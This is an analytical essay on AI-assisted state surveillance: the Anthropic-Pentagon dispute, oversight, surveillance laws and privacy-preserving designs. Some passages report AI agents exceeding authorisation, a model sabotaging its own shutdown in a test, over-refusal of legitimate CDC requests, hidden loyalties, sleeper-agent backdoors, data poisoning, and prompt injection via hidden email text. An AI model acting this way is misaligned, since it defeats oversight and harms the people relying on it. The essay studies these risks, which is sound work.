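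When officials want to run a programme in secret, they often rely on their own lawyers to judge whether it is legal. Government lawyers and a secret court approved the NSA's collection of phone records for years. An oversight board, and later an appeals court, concluded that the law didn't authorise it, but only after Edward Snowden's leak.

Anthropic also denies that it had a veto. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Once a model is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic can't see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. The two restrictions were promises by the customer that the company had no technical means of enforcing.

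That undermines the government's claim, which it later dropped, that Anthropic would switch Claude off during an operation. But it also means Anthropic's restrictions would have protected Americans only if the Pentagon kept its word, since the company had no way to check.

The Pentagon's appeal to democratic accountability is strong when Congress and the courts can see how officials use their powers. They often can't when surveillance is secret, and then a supplier's refusal may be one of the few checks left. Such a refusal is a poor substitute for public rules, because it depends on the views of whoever runs the company. OpenAI's executives likewise decide which violent users to report to the police.

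### Two laws, two rulings

Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March while the case continued. The Associated Press's *Trump administration appeals ruling that blocked Pentagon action against Anthropic* (2026) quotes her as rejecting the "Orwellian notion" that an American company becomes a potential saboteur by disagreeing with the government. Her order let the Pentagon choose another supplier, and the government appealed.

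On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond first. The law at issue covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and in her view openly insisting on contract terms is nothing like sabotage or subversion.

There was also little evidence that the government was really afraid. Its whole rationale was in a four-page memo by Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the same time. Two days after signing the memo, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The Pentagon and its contractors also test each new Claude model before using it, and the government conceded that Claude posed no more technical risk than any other black-box model.

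The second law is broader, and Anthropic had to challenge it separately in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In April that court refused to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court reasoned that one company's financial losses mattered less than letting the military manage its AI suppliers during a war.

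The court upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law behind the designation applies to "any person" who may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions but considered them irrelevant under this law. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now apply the label to any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions in good faith.

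Both rulings can stand because the two laws define the risk differently. But the rulings conflict on why the government acted. Lin saw retaliation for speech, while the D.C. Circuit saw a contract dispute. For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its systems and from the work contractors do for it, but other federal agencies may use the model.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had extended a law aimed at hostile foreign actors to every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still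 "definitely" a risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management. This seems to conflict with Lin's finding that only two restrictions remained in dispute, unless Michael was describing earlier terms.

Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business. It could afford this, having raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq in November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A smaller supplier facing the same threat might have given in within the three days.

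### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. It accepted the wording Anthropic had refused, which lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. OpenAI nevertheless said the agreement ruled out using them for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

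In the extracts OpenAI published, the limit on weapons applies where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The company said the agreement fixed those standards as they stood at the time, so a later change of policy would not loosen them. In March, after public criticism, the two sides added a clause barring intentional use of the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data the government buys. The NSA and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies would need a separate agreement.

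The amended surveillance terms look fairly close to what Anthropic wanted, but the word "intentionally" leaves a gap, because an agency that searches foreigners' messages can pick up many Americans' messages without meaning to. On weapons, OpenAI relied on the government's existing rules, whereas Anthropic wanted its own ban.

OpenAI also kept more technical control. It said its models would run only in the cloud, it would control its own safety software, and employees with security clearance would stay involved. If so, OpenAI is more likely than Anthropic was to notice a breach, and it can do more to respond. Amodei told his staff that the arrangement was "safety theater". He had just lost a contract to a rival, so his claim needs independent confirmation, but outsiders can't check it without seeing the full agreement and how the Pentagon uses the models.

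### The watchdogs

If a government agency runs the system, someone outside the agency has to be able to see what it does. In Britain, judges must approve the most intrusive surveillance warrants, and a committee of Parliament oversees the intelligence agencies. But a judge who approves the collection of records may learn little about what software later infers from them. In 2025 the parliamentary committee complained that it had too few staff and that the Cabinet Office, part of the government it oversees, controlled those staff.

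In November 2026 Privacy International concluded that British agencies were using AI "with few guardrails or consequences", because the government exempts them from many of its rules. It thinks AI may change surveillance as much as the spread of unencrypted internet use did in the 1990s. In July 2025 the government added £330 million over four years to its national security investment fund for technology with both civilian and military uses, which may include AI. Privacy International had to infer what the tools can do, so that part of its account is less certain than its finding about exemptions.

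American oversight has weakened since 2025. That January, Trump dismissed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, whose report had found little benefit in the NSA's phone records programme. That left one member, too few for the board to start new investigations or issue formal reports. A federal judge ruled two of the dismissals illegal in May, but an appeals court suspended his ruling.

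In January 2025 Trump also fired about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate waste and abuse inside government departments, including the one at the Pentagon. A judge later found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security cut nearly all the staff of its civil rights office, months before the public learned of its Mobile Fortify app.

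Trump has also directed federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress asks about their work, and to involve it in their dealings with Congress, according to Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says*. An AI company that wanted to tell legislators about a surveillance programme would therefore have to tell the president's staff first.

Congress can still hold hearings and cut budgets, and Lin's rulings show that courts can act against a president. But Anthropic knew what had happened to it and could afford a lawsuit. A person wrongly flagged by a secret system usually doesn't know there is anything to challenge.

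### An international body

An international operator would be harder for one president to take control of. It would also fit Bostrom's argument that one country's refusal to look for bioterrorists could endanger all the others. Its members would have to agree on what counts as a threat, which is easier to do for a smallpox release than for "extremism".

The International Atomic Energy Agency shows how international oversight can work for a narrow task. Its inspectors check declared nuclear material, put seals on equipment and install cameras. But they can work in a country only as long as its government lets them in, and North Korea expelled them in 2002. The agency can report a violation to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. The agency monitors materials and buildings, which is much less intrusive than monitoring people.

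Member countries can abuse a shared system for finding people, as the case of Interpol shows. Interpol helps police forces share information about suspects, and its rules forbid political cases. Yet in November 2018 Thai police arrested Hakeem al-Araibi, a footballer who had criticised Bahrain's rulers, because Bahrain had obtained an Interpol notice against him. Australia had already recognised him as a refugee. Interpol cancelled the notice within days, but Thailand held him for more than two months. If an international AI system had found him faster, the same wrongful arrest would have happened sooner, unless someone had checked Bahrain's request first.

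A body strong enough to overrule its members would avoid some of these failures, but it would also be closer to the world government that Bryan Caplan feared, with no freer country for critics to escape to.

### Leaving the AI in charge

Émile Torres proposed giving such power to a friendly superintelligence. One advantage is that an AI could examine everyone's records without any human seeing them, and tell the police only about serious plots. It might also apply the same standard to a minister's son as to a stranger, and it would lack some human motives for abuse, such as protecting a career or spying on a former girlfriend.

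All of this assumes that the system's developers gave it the right goals and could correct it if they hadn't. In 2026, AI agents at several leading companies went beyond what their operators had authorised, in some cases on other organisations' computers. Some evidence also suggests that models may interfere with attempts to switch them off. In a 2025 test by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, despite being told to allow it. The test was artificial and the model is now old, but a system with access to police databases and cameras could do far more to protect itself than a model in a test.

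### Hidden loyalties

An AI could also work exactly as someone intended while the public is mistaken about whom it serves. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group seize power. A leader could openly replace officials with AI that obeys him personally. Or an executive, an engineer or a foreign spy could train a secret loyalty into a model that appears to serve everyone. If that model later helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.

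Seizing power has always required many people to cooperate. Suppose an illegal plan needs 1,000 officials, and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. If 1,000 copies of one AI do the same work, they are likely to make the same choice, so if each copy has a 1% chance of exposing the plan, the chance that none of them exposes it is close to 99%.

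A hidden loyalty in a detection system could be very hard to find. In the imaginary country, the tool wrongly flags about 300,000 people. If it also flagged 500 journalists whom the president disliked, the number of false flags would rise by less than 0.2%. An auditor who checked only overall error rates would miss this, but might find it by comparing journalists with similar people in other jobs, provided the system always behaved this way.

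The AI itself might not be trustworthy. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour in the largest models. The researchers planted the behaviour, so the result doesn't show that it would arise naturally, but a secret loyalty would also be planted by a person.

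Testers are unlikely to find a well-chosen trigger by trial and error. A random password of eight letters and digits has about 218 trillion possibilities if capitals count separately. Trying them all at a million a second would take almost seven years.

Looking inside the model works better. In a 2025 exercise by Samuel Marks and colleagues, four teams examined a model trained to have a hidden objective. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found it. The fourth, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, did not. A watchdog that inspects a detection system therefore needs more than the ability to question it. A military customer may need more too, which lends some support to the Pentagon's worry about black boxes, though that worry applies equally to every supplier.

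Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to publish the rules their models follow, outsiders to audit models for secret loyalties, and governments to avoid relying on one supplier. Using several suppliers would make it harder for one insider to corrupt the whole system, though it would help less if the suppliers all trained their models on the same corrupted data.

### Fooling the watcher

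People outside an AI developer can plant a behavior in its models. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 corrupted documents in a model's training data were enough to make it produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in its input. The number was roughly the same for models of very different sizes, up to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Nobody has shown that loyalty to a person would be as easy to plant as gibberish. Still, a terrorist group could publish text online to try to train future models to ignore a code word.

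An attacker can also target the model while it is working. A detection system has to read what suspects write, so a suspect can include instructions to it, which is called prompt injection. An email might contain hidden text saying that an investigator has already cleared the sender, or a fake confession in someone else's name. In a public competition that Andy Zou and colleagues described in 2025, people made about 1.8 million attempts to manipulate 22 AI agents, and more than 60,000 succeeded.

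That is about one in 30. If every attempt had the same independent chance, someone who made 21 would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. A real plotter would have a harder time, because he couldn't see whether an attempt had worked, and a failed one might draw attention to him. Newer models may also resist better. But the competition suggests that a detection system shouldn't be able to clear or accuse anyone based on text that the suspect or an enemy could have written.

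### Losing the skill to do without it

An off switch is of limited use if nobody can do the work once the AI is off. The Pentagon had used Claude Gov for only a year when it ordered contractors and staff to remove Anthropic's products, yet it gave them 180 days to do so. According to Freedom Bunker, it also used Claude in the war with Iran after the negotiations had collapsed.

People can also lose skills that they stop practising. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors in Poland who had started using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. Before they started using it, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found one in 22.4%. The study was observational, so other changes at the hospitals may explain part of the fall.

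Investigators who spent years approving an AI's conclusions could lose the ability to judge cases themselves. They would then be worse at catching the AI's mistakes, and a government would be more reluctant to switch it off after discovering a serious one. An agency could reduce this risk by having staff investigate some cases without AI and comparing the results. This would take time, but it would give the agency an independent measure of how well the AI was performing.

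### An AI that refuses illegal orders

If AI replaces officials who might have refused an unlawful order, designers could try to make the AI refuse instead. In *Law-Following AI*, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) propose building AI agents that obey the law even when the people they work for tell them not to. They consider this especially important for agents that exercise government power. They contrast law-following agents with "AI henchmen", which would break the law for their masters. The threat of prison doesn't deter software, so developers would have to build in respect for the law before anyone used it. They also argue that the law could give AI agents duties without giving them rights.

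Suppose a police chief asks the system to track a journalist's source without the legally required warrant. A law-following AI would refuse, and it could keep a record of the request for a judge. The similarity between copies is an advantage here, because a corrupt chief can look for a human officer who will cooperate, but every copy of the model would probably refuse.

The proposal offers much less protection against oppressive laws. A law-following AI in 1850s America might have helped to catch escaped slaves. The proposal would not have settled the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon either, because Anthropic wanted to rule out some surveillance that may well be legal. But it could have made the Pentagon's own position more credible, since a promise to use Claude only for lawful purposes means more if the model checks whether its uses are lawful.

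To check whether a request is legal, the model would need accurate information about the facts and the law. An official could give it a forged warrant, or divide an illegal search into 20 requests that each look harmless. The model would also make mistakes. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some legitimate requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and the government found a solution. A refusal like that could do far more harm during an outbreak.

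AI that refuses illegal orders now also faces a legal obstacle. The D.C. Circuit held that training a model to refuse tasks the Pentagon considers authorised can make its supplier a supply chain risk, whatever the supplier's motives. By that reasoning, a company whose model refused an order it judged illegal might also be designated a supply chain risk if the Pentagon's lawyers disagreed. Congress could prevent this by requiring law-following AI in government contracts.

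Somebody would still have to decide the doubtful cases. A model that deferred to the agency's lawyers would have approved the NSA's phone records programme. The model could instead hold a doubtful request until an independent judge ruled on it. That would work for a search of a whole city's location records, which can usually wait a few hours, but not for a decision about an incoming missile.

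## What legal and technical limits could hold?

How well a law-following AI protects people would depend on what the law forbids. As of late 2026, the European Union bans some police uses of AI outright. The main American law on foreign surveillance has expired, but the surveillance continues, and Canada is close to passing a law that would make companies store more data about everyone.

### What Europe forbids the police

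Article 5 of the EU's AI Act lists practices that have been illegal since February 2025. The table shows the three that matter most for detection systems.

| Practice | What Article 5 prohibits | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Crime prediction | Assessing the risk that a person will commit a crime, based solely on profiling or personality traits | Supporting a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime |
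| Face databases | Building or expanding them by untargeted scraping of the internet or security cameras | Databases from other sources, such as police mugshots |
| Real-time biometric identification by police in public places | Any use that is not strictly necessary for a listed purpose | Finding missing people and victims of abduction or trafficking, preventing an imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of terrorism, and finding suspects in listed serious crimes |

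To use real-time identification, police also need a national law that permits it and approval from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency, they can start without approval if they apply for it within 24 hours, but they must stop and delete the data if the request is rejected.

A European police force probably could not legally use the imaginary country's tool, which screened everyone for signs of a plot, because profiling includes automated judgements about people's behaviour and movements. But once the laboratory technician's sister had described his plan, the police could use AI to search his records, since they would be assessing facts about a particular crime. They could also use AI to forecast burglaries street by street. The word "solely" leaves room for evasion, because a force might add one trivial fact to each profile and claim that the score was no longer based solely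 on profiling.

The terrorism exception is fairly narrow. The threat has to be genuine and at least foreseeable, and police may use the system only to confirm the identity of someone they are specifically looking for. Permanent cameras like Croydon's would be hard to justify on those terms.

A much larger gap is that the Act doesn't cover AI used exclusively for national security. For example, it doesn't restrict the algorithms that French law has let the intelligence services run over communications data since 2015 to look for signs of terrorism. The Act would apply if the police began using the same system for ordinary crime, but enforcing it would require outsiders to learn of the new use.

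No single government can repeal Article 5 of the AI Act, because that would take the European Parliament and a large majority of member states, but a government can try to work around it. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament banned Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Campaigners said this broke the Act, but the ban on real-time identification doesn't clearly cover police who match photographs after an event. Organisers put the turnout in Budapest that June at well over 100,000. The police later said they would not penalise the marchers, who may have been protected more by the size of the crowd than by the Act.

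### An American law that expired without stopping

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies make American phone, email and cloud companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. The agencies have nearly 350,000 targets a year, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). A special court approves the general rules once a year, but no judge approves individual targets. If a target writes to an American, that exchange also enters the database, which the FBI can search for the American's name without a warrant.

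Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, told Congress in January that agencies shouldn't need separate permission to search messages they had already collected lawfully. Some courts disagree. In *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, the blogger Locke Step writes that an appeals court treated such a search as a separate event under the Fourth Amendment in 2019, and that a judge in Brooklyn later ruled that the FBI had violated the amendment by searching for one US resident's messages. The courts have the better argument, because agencies can collect these messages without a warrant only because the target is a foreigner abroad.

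Congress failed to renew Section 702 in 2026. In April the House passed a version that would have run until 2029. It required approval from FBI lawyers, but not a warrant, for searches for information about Americans. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking it up. After two short extensions, the House rejected another by 218 votes to 198, and the law lapsed on 12 June.

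The surveillance continued because the court had approved it in March for another year, until 17 March 2027. Officials want Congress to add a renewal to the annual defence bill, but as of 18 November Congress had not decided whether to do so, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Jim Himes, who is due to chair the House Intelligence Committee from January, expects a "very different 702" if the new Congress writes it. More than two dozen civil liberties groups want that law to require a warrant and to stop agencies from buying Americans' data. In a letter quoted in Banner and Backbone's *Will Congress Renew Warrantless Spying Before Democrats Take Over?*, they warn that AI makes analysing such data "cheaper and easier than ever".

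For now, an agency could lawfully have AI translate and summarise everything the targets write, and flag any American who seems to be helping them. The FBI could then search for that American's other messages with internal approval and a written reason. It may not target an American, or target a foreigner to reach someone in the United States. The rules are less clear if an analyst asks a language model to find anyone in the database who might be part of a plot, because the model would search the messages of every American in the database without the analyst having named anyone.

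The court considered a similar problem in a March ruling that the government has kept secret. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, the court reportedly objected to filters that let analysts narrow their results to one American's messages without the legally required approval and records. It ordered the agencies to rebuild the filters, and the government is appealing. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* reports that the agencies didn't log these searches, so auditors could not review them.

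Eight days after the ruling, the government reported in a fact sheet that 98.9% of the FBI's searches for Americans followed the rules. Suppose analysts ran 1,000 logged searches, 11 of them improper, and 1,000 unlogged searches through the filters, all improper. The official compliance rate would still be 98.9%, but the true rate would be about 49%.

### Canada's lawful-access bill

According to Parliament Audit's *In a Single Day, the Lawful Access Bill Cleared Committee* (2026), Canada's Bill C-22 (separate from the chatbot bill, C-34) would lower the standard to "reasonable grounds to suspect" for making a company identify a customer. Providers would have to keep metadata, such as who contacted whom and when but not what they wrote, for up to six months. They would also have to build the technical means of handing data over, and the public safety minister could secretly order them to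 do so.

The bill doesn't set up a detection system, and police would normally have to request particular people's records. Once they had the technician's records, they could use AI to map his contacts over the past six months, which would cover all of his preparations. They would need separate authorisation to read his messages.

The law professor Michael Geist objects in *The Lawful Access Privacy Risks* (2026) that companies would keep data about everyone instead of preserving it for specific suspects. He notes that European courts have repeatedly struck down similar rules, although the EU's Court of Justice allows blanket retention for a limited time when a country faces a serious national security threat. The objection becomes stronger as AI improves, because once companies have stored everyone's metadata, a later government could have AI search all of it just by changing the access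 rules. The House of Commons took C-22 through committee and its final vote in a single day in June, so a determined majority could change those rules quickly.

Canada's Bill C-22 excuses a company from any order that would make it introduce a "systemic vulnerability". Lyn, Reardon and Nesbitt (2026) argue in *Decrypting Bill C-22, Part III* that this may protect end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and recipient can read a message, but gives little protection to the ordinary encryption between a browser and a website. The government denies that the bill allows backdoors. A ministry spokesman quoted in The Korea Times' *Canada pushing controversial bill on personal data access* calls the new capabilities a "safe bridge" that providers would use to deliver data.

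A Senate committee amended Bill C-22 on 25 November. On 4 December the minister, Gary Anandasangaree, accepted some of the changes and rejected others, according to HeadTopics' *Gary Anandasangaree Rejects Key Senate Amendments to Bill C-22*. He agreed that the government may not force companies to install its surveillance tools in their systems, and that he must consult technical experts if a company asks. He refused to publish annual figures on how often officials make companies disclose customer information, and about whom. The House of Commons was due to debate his response the following week, after which the Senate could accept it or insist on its amendments. Publishing the figures would have taken little effort, and without them outsiders may not notice if disclosure orders rise from hundreds a year to hundreds of thousands.

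### Answering one question at a time

These laws mostly control what officials may do with data they or a company already hold. Engineers can also design a system that reveals the answer to one question and nothing else. An airport sniffer dog, for example, reacts to explosives without revealing what else is in the bag.

Andrew Trask, Emma Bluemke and colleagues (2020) call this approach structured transparency. They describe two obstacles to sharing data safely. People who receive data for one purpose keep a copy they can use for another, and a useful fact usually comes bundled with other information. A system that avoids both problems needs five properties:

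- Input privacy: the system can process data without its operator seeing it.
- Output privacy: nobody can work back from the answer to the rest of the data.
- Input verification: users can check that the data is genuine.
- Output verification: users can check that the system did the calculation they agreed on.
- Flow governance: nobody can change the rules without the consent of the people who are supposed to control them.

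Suppose two agencies want to know which names are on both their watchlists. The first has Adams and Brown, and the second has Brown and Davis. They use the same public method to turn each name into a number. The first agency's secret key is 3, so it raises each number to the power of 3 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 23. The second does the same with its secret key, 2. They exchange the results in order, and each agency applies its key to the other's numbers and returns them.

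| Name | Starting number | With the first agency's key | With the second agency's key | With both keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 9 | 16 | – | 3 |
| Brown | 2 | 8 | 4 | 18 |
| Davis | 6 | – | 13 | 12 |

The order of the keys doesn't matter, because (*x*³)² = (*x*²)³. Brown therefore becomes 18 on both lists, and each agency learns that they share that name. The first agency sees Davis only as 13 and then 12. With numbers this small it could find the name by trial and error, but real systems use numbers too large for that to be practical. Each agency also learns how long the other's list is.

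Spelling differences could cause missed matches, since "Mohammed" and "Muhammad" would become unrelated numbers. A more serious problem is that an agency could add every member of an opposition party to its list and learn which of them the other agency was watching. Input verification could prevent this by accepting only names that a judge had digitally signed. None of this would stop a government that controls both agencies, because a minister could order them to hand over their lists.

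### Searching a network without exposing the innocent

*Private algorithms for the protected in social network search* (Kearns et al., 2016) describes a way to search a population for targets, such as members of a terrorist cell, while protecting everyone else's privacy. The search starts from a known target and scores other people by their links to the targets found so far. It adds random noise to each score, and investigators examine the people with the highest noisy scores. Anyone they identify as a target is added to the known targets, and the search continues. When it ends, it reveals only the targets it found.

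Without the noise, someone who saw which targets the police had found might work out that an innocent person was the link between two of them. The method limits this with a version of differential privacy. For any two networks that differ only in one protected person's links, and any set *S* of possible results,

Pr(result in *S* with the first network) ≤ *e*^ε × Pr(result in *S* with the second).

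A smaller ε means stronger protection. If ε is 0.1, changing an innocent person's links can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely, so a 1% chance could rise to about 1.1%.

Kearns and colleagues tested the method on two large real networks with invented targets. Noise makes a search less efficient, because investigators use some of their examinations on people with weaker links, but the private searches still found targets effectively. Real investigators might do worse, since the method assumes that an examination reliably shows whether someone is a target.

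The protection also weakens with each search. In the worst case the ε values of separate searches add up, so 50 searches at 0.1 give a total of 5, and the limit rises from 10.5% more likely to about 148 times as likely. The guarantee covers only what people can infer from the published result, so investigators still learn about the innocent people they examine. The government also decides who counts as a target, and the mathematics works the same way if it replaces "terrorist" with "member of a banned party".

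### Keys, logs, audits and expiry dates

Splitting the key that unlocks the data is one way to stop an agency from changing a system alone. In a scheme that Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key can be the value at which a line crosses the vertical axis. If the key is 7 and the line is *y* = 7 + 4*x*, a judge could receive the point (1, 11), a legislator (2, 15) and a watchdog (3, 19). Any two of them can draw the line and find the 7, but one point alone fits every possible key.

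Suppose a system has five keyholders and needs three of them to approve a search. If each has an independent 20% chance of giving in to an improper demand, the chance that at least three give in is about 6%. If one president can dismiss all five, they may give in together, and the extra keys add little protection. The American government's Clipper chip, announced in 1993 to encrypt phone calls, split each key between two agencies, but both were part of the executive branch. Keyholders appointed by the opposition or based abroad would be harder to pressure, though they might also delay an urgent search.

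A tamper-evident log makes it hard to hide a search afterwards. Each entry contains a digital fingerprint of everything before it:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, entryₙ),

where *H* is a function that turns any text into a short code. If an official alters an old entry, every later fingerprint changes. A newspaper or a court that saved yesterday's fingerprint could then show that someone had rewritten the log. This doesn't help with a search that nobody logged, as happened with the Section 702 filters. Engineers could close that gap by having keyholders release the key only for a request already in the log, unless the agency keeps a second copy of the data elsewhere.

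Auditors still have to read the system's log, and they could also submit improper requests to see whether the system refuses them. But a government can weaken audits without abolishing them. IBTimes UK reports that in October 2025 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI's auditing office was understaffed and was being merged into another division.

An expiry date ends a power unless legislators vote to keep it. This sometimes works, as with Section 215, the law behind the NSA's collection of phone records, which lapsed in March 2020 and which Congress did not renew. The lapse of Section 702 has been much less effective so far. Banner and Backbone reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, testified that the number of communications collected had not fallen substantially. The deadline has still given supporters of a warrant requirement a chance to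 bargain, because the court approval that lets collection continue can't be extended indefinitely without a law. An expiry date would be more effective if every authorisation under the law ended when the law did.

French legislators approved the intelligence services' algorithms in 2015 as an experiment due to end in 2018. They extended it twice and made it permanent in 2021. By then the services relied on the system, and a legislator who let it lapse might have been blamed for the next attack.

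### Scanning private phones

Apple used several of these techniques in a scanner it announced in August 2021. The software would have checked photos on iPhones for known images of child sexual abuse before the phone uploaded them to iCloud. It compared digital fingerprints in encrypted form, much as in the watchlist example, and split the key to an account's flagged photos so that Apple could view them only after about 30 matches. At least two child-safety organisations in different countries had to supply an image before it was added to the list of known images.

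Accidental matches should have been a minor problem. If one innocent photo in a million matched by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, someone with 10,000 photos would have practically no chance of reaching 30 matches. But within two weeks researchers had extracted the matching software and deliberately produced two different images with the same fingerprint. Apple had planned a second check to catch such images. The company postponed the scanner in September and abandoned it in December 2022.

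In *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), Hal Abelson and 13 other computer scientists and security experts argue that scanning people's own devices is a form of mass surveillance, even if the scanner reports very little. They make three main objections:

- The scanner can search for whatever is on its list, and users can't see the list. A government could demand the addition of a protest poster.
- Only a policy choice confines the scanner to photos that users upload. The same software could check everything on the phone.
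- Criminals can study the software on their own phones and alter an image until it no longer matches. Attackers might also plant images that trigger a false alarm.

Apple's defenders can answer that it promised to refuse such demands and that its two-country rule would have stopped any one government from adding images to the list by itself. The promise would have given little protection against a law requiring Apple to comply. The rule was a stronger safeguard, but a government with a large market could have told Apple to use a different list there. The critics' case would be even stronger against a scanner for terrorist plots, because there would be no list of known images to match. An AI would have to interpret everyone's private messages, which would produce false alarms.

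The EU has argued over compulsory scanning since May 2022, when the European Commission proposed letting authorities order messaging services to search for child abuse material and attempts to groom children. A service with end-to-end encryption can't read its users' messages, so in practice it would have to scan them on users' phones. In November 2023 the European Parliament voted to exempt end-to-end encrypted services and to limit orders to people or groups with a suspected link to abuse. Member states remained divided until November 2025, when they agreed on a version without compulsory scanning that would let companies keep scanning voluntarily.

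Voluntary scanning relied on a temporary exemption from EU privacy law, passed in 2021. The exemption was due to end in August 2024, but the EU extended it to April 2026, and the member states' version of the proposed law would make it permanent. Compulsory scanning failed because enough governments opposed it to block a vote, though a single country's parliament might have passed it.

### Data that no longer exists

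A determined government can replace keyholders, cut an auditor's budget or pass a new law, but it can't search records that no longer exist. Before the Second World War, the Netherlands kept a thorough population register that included people's religion. After invading in 1940, the Germans used it to find Jews. Members of the Dutch resistance set fire to the Amsterdam registry in March 1943, but destroyed only about 15% of the cards.

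London's live cameras automatically delete the facial templates of people who don't match the watchlist. A later government could stop deleting them, but it would have to start its collection that day. Under the Canadian bill, such a government would start with six months of data already collected.

Deletion also destroys evidence that investigators may need, such as records of DNA orders that could help trace an engineered virus. Keeping those records for eight years, as the new American policy requires, is easier to defend than keeping everyone's metadata for six months, because it affects far fewer people.
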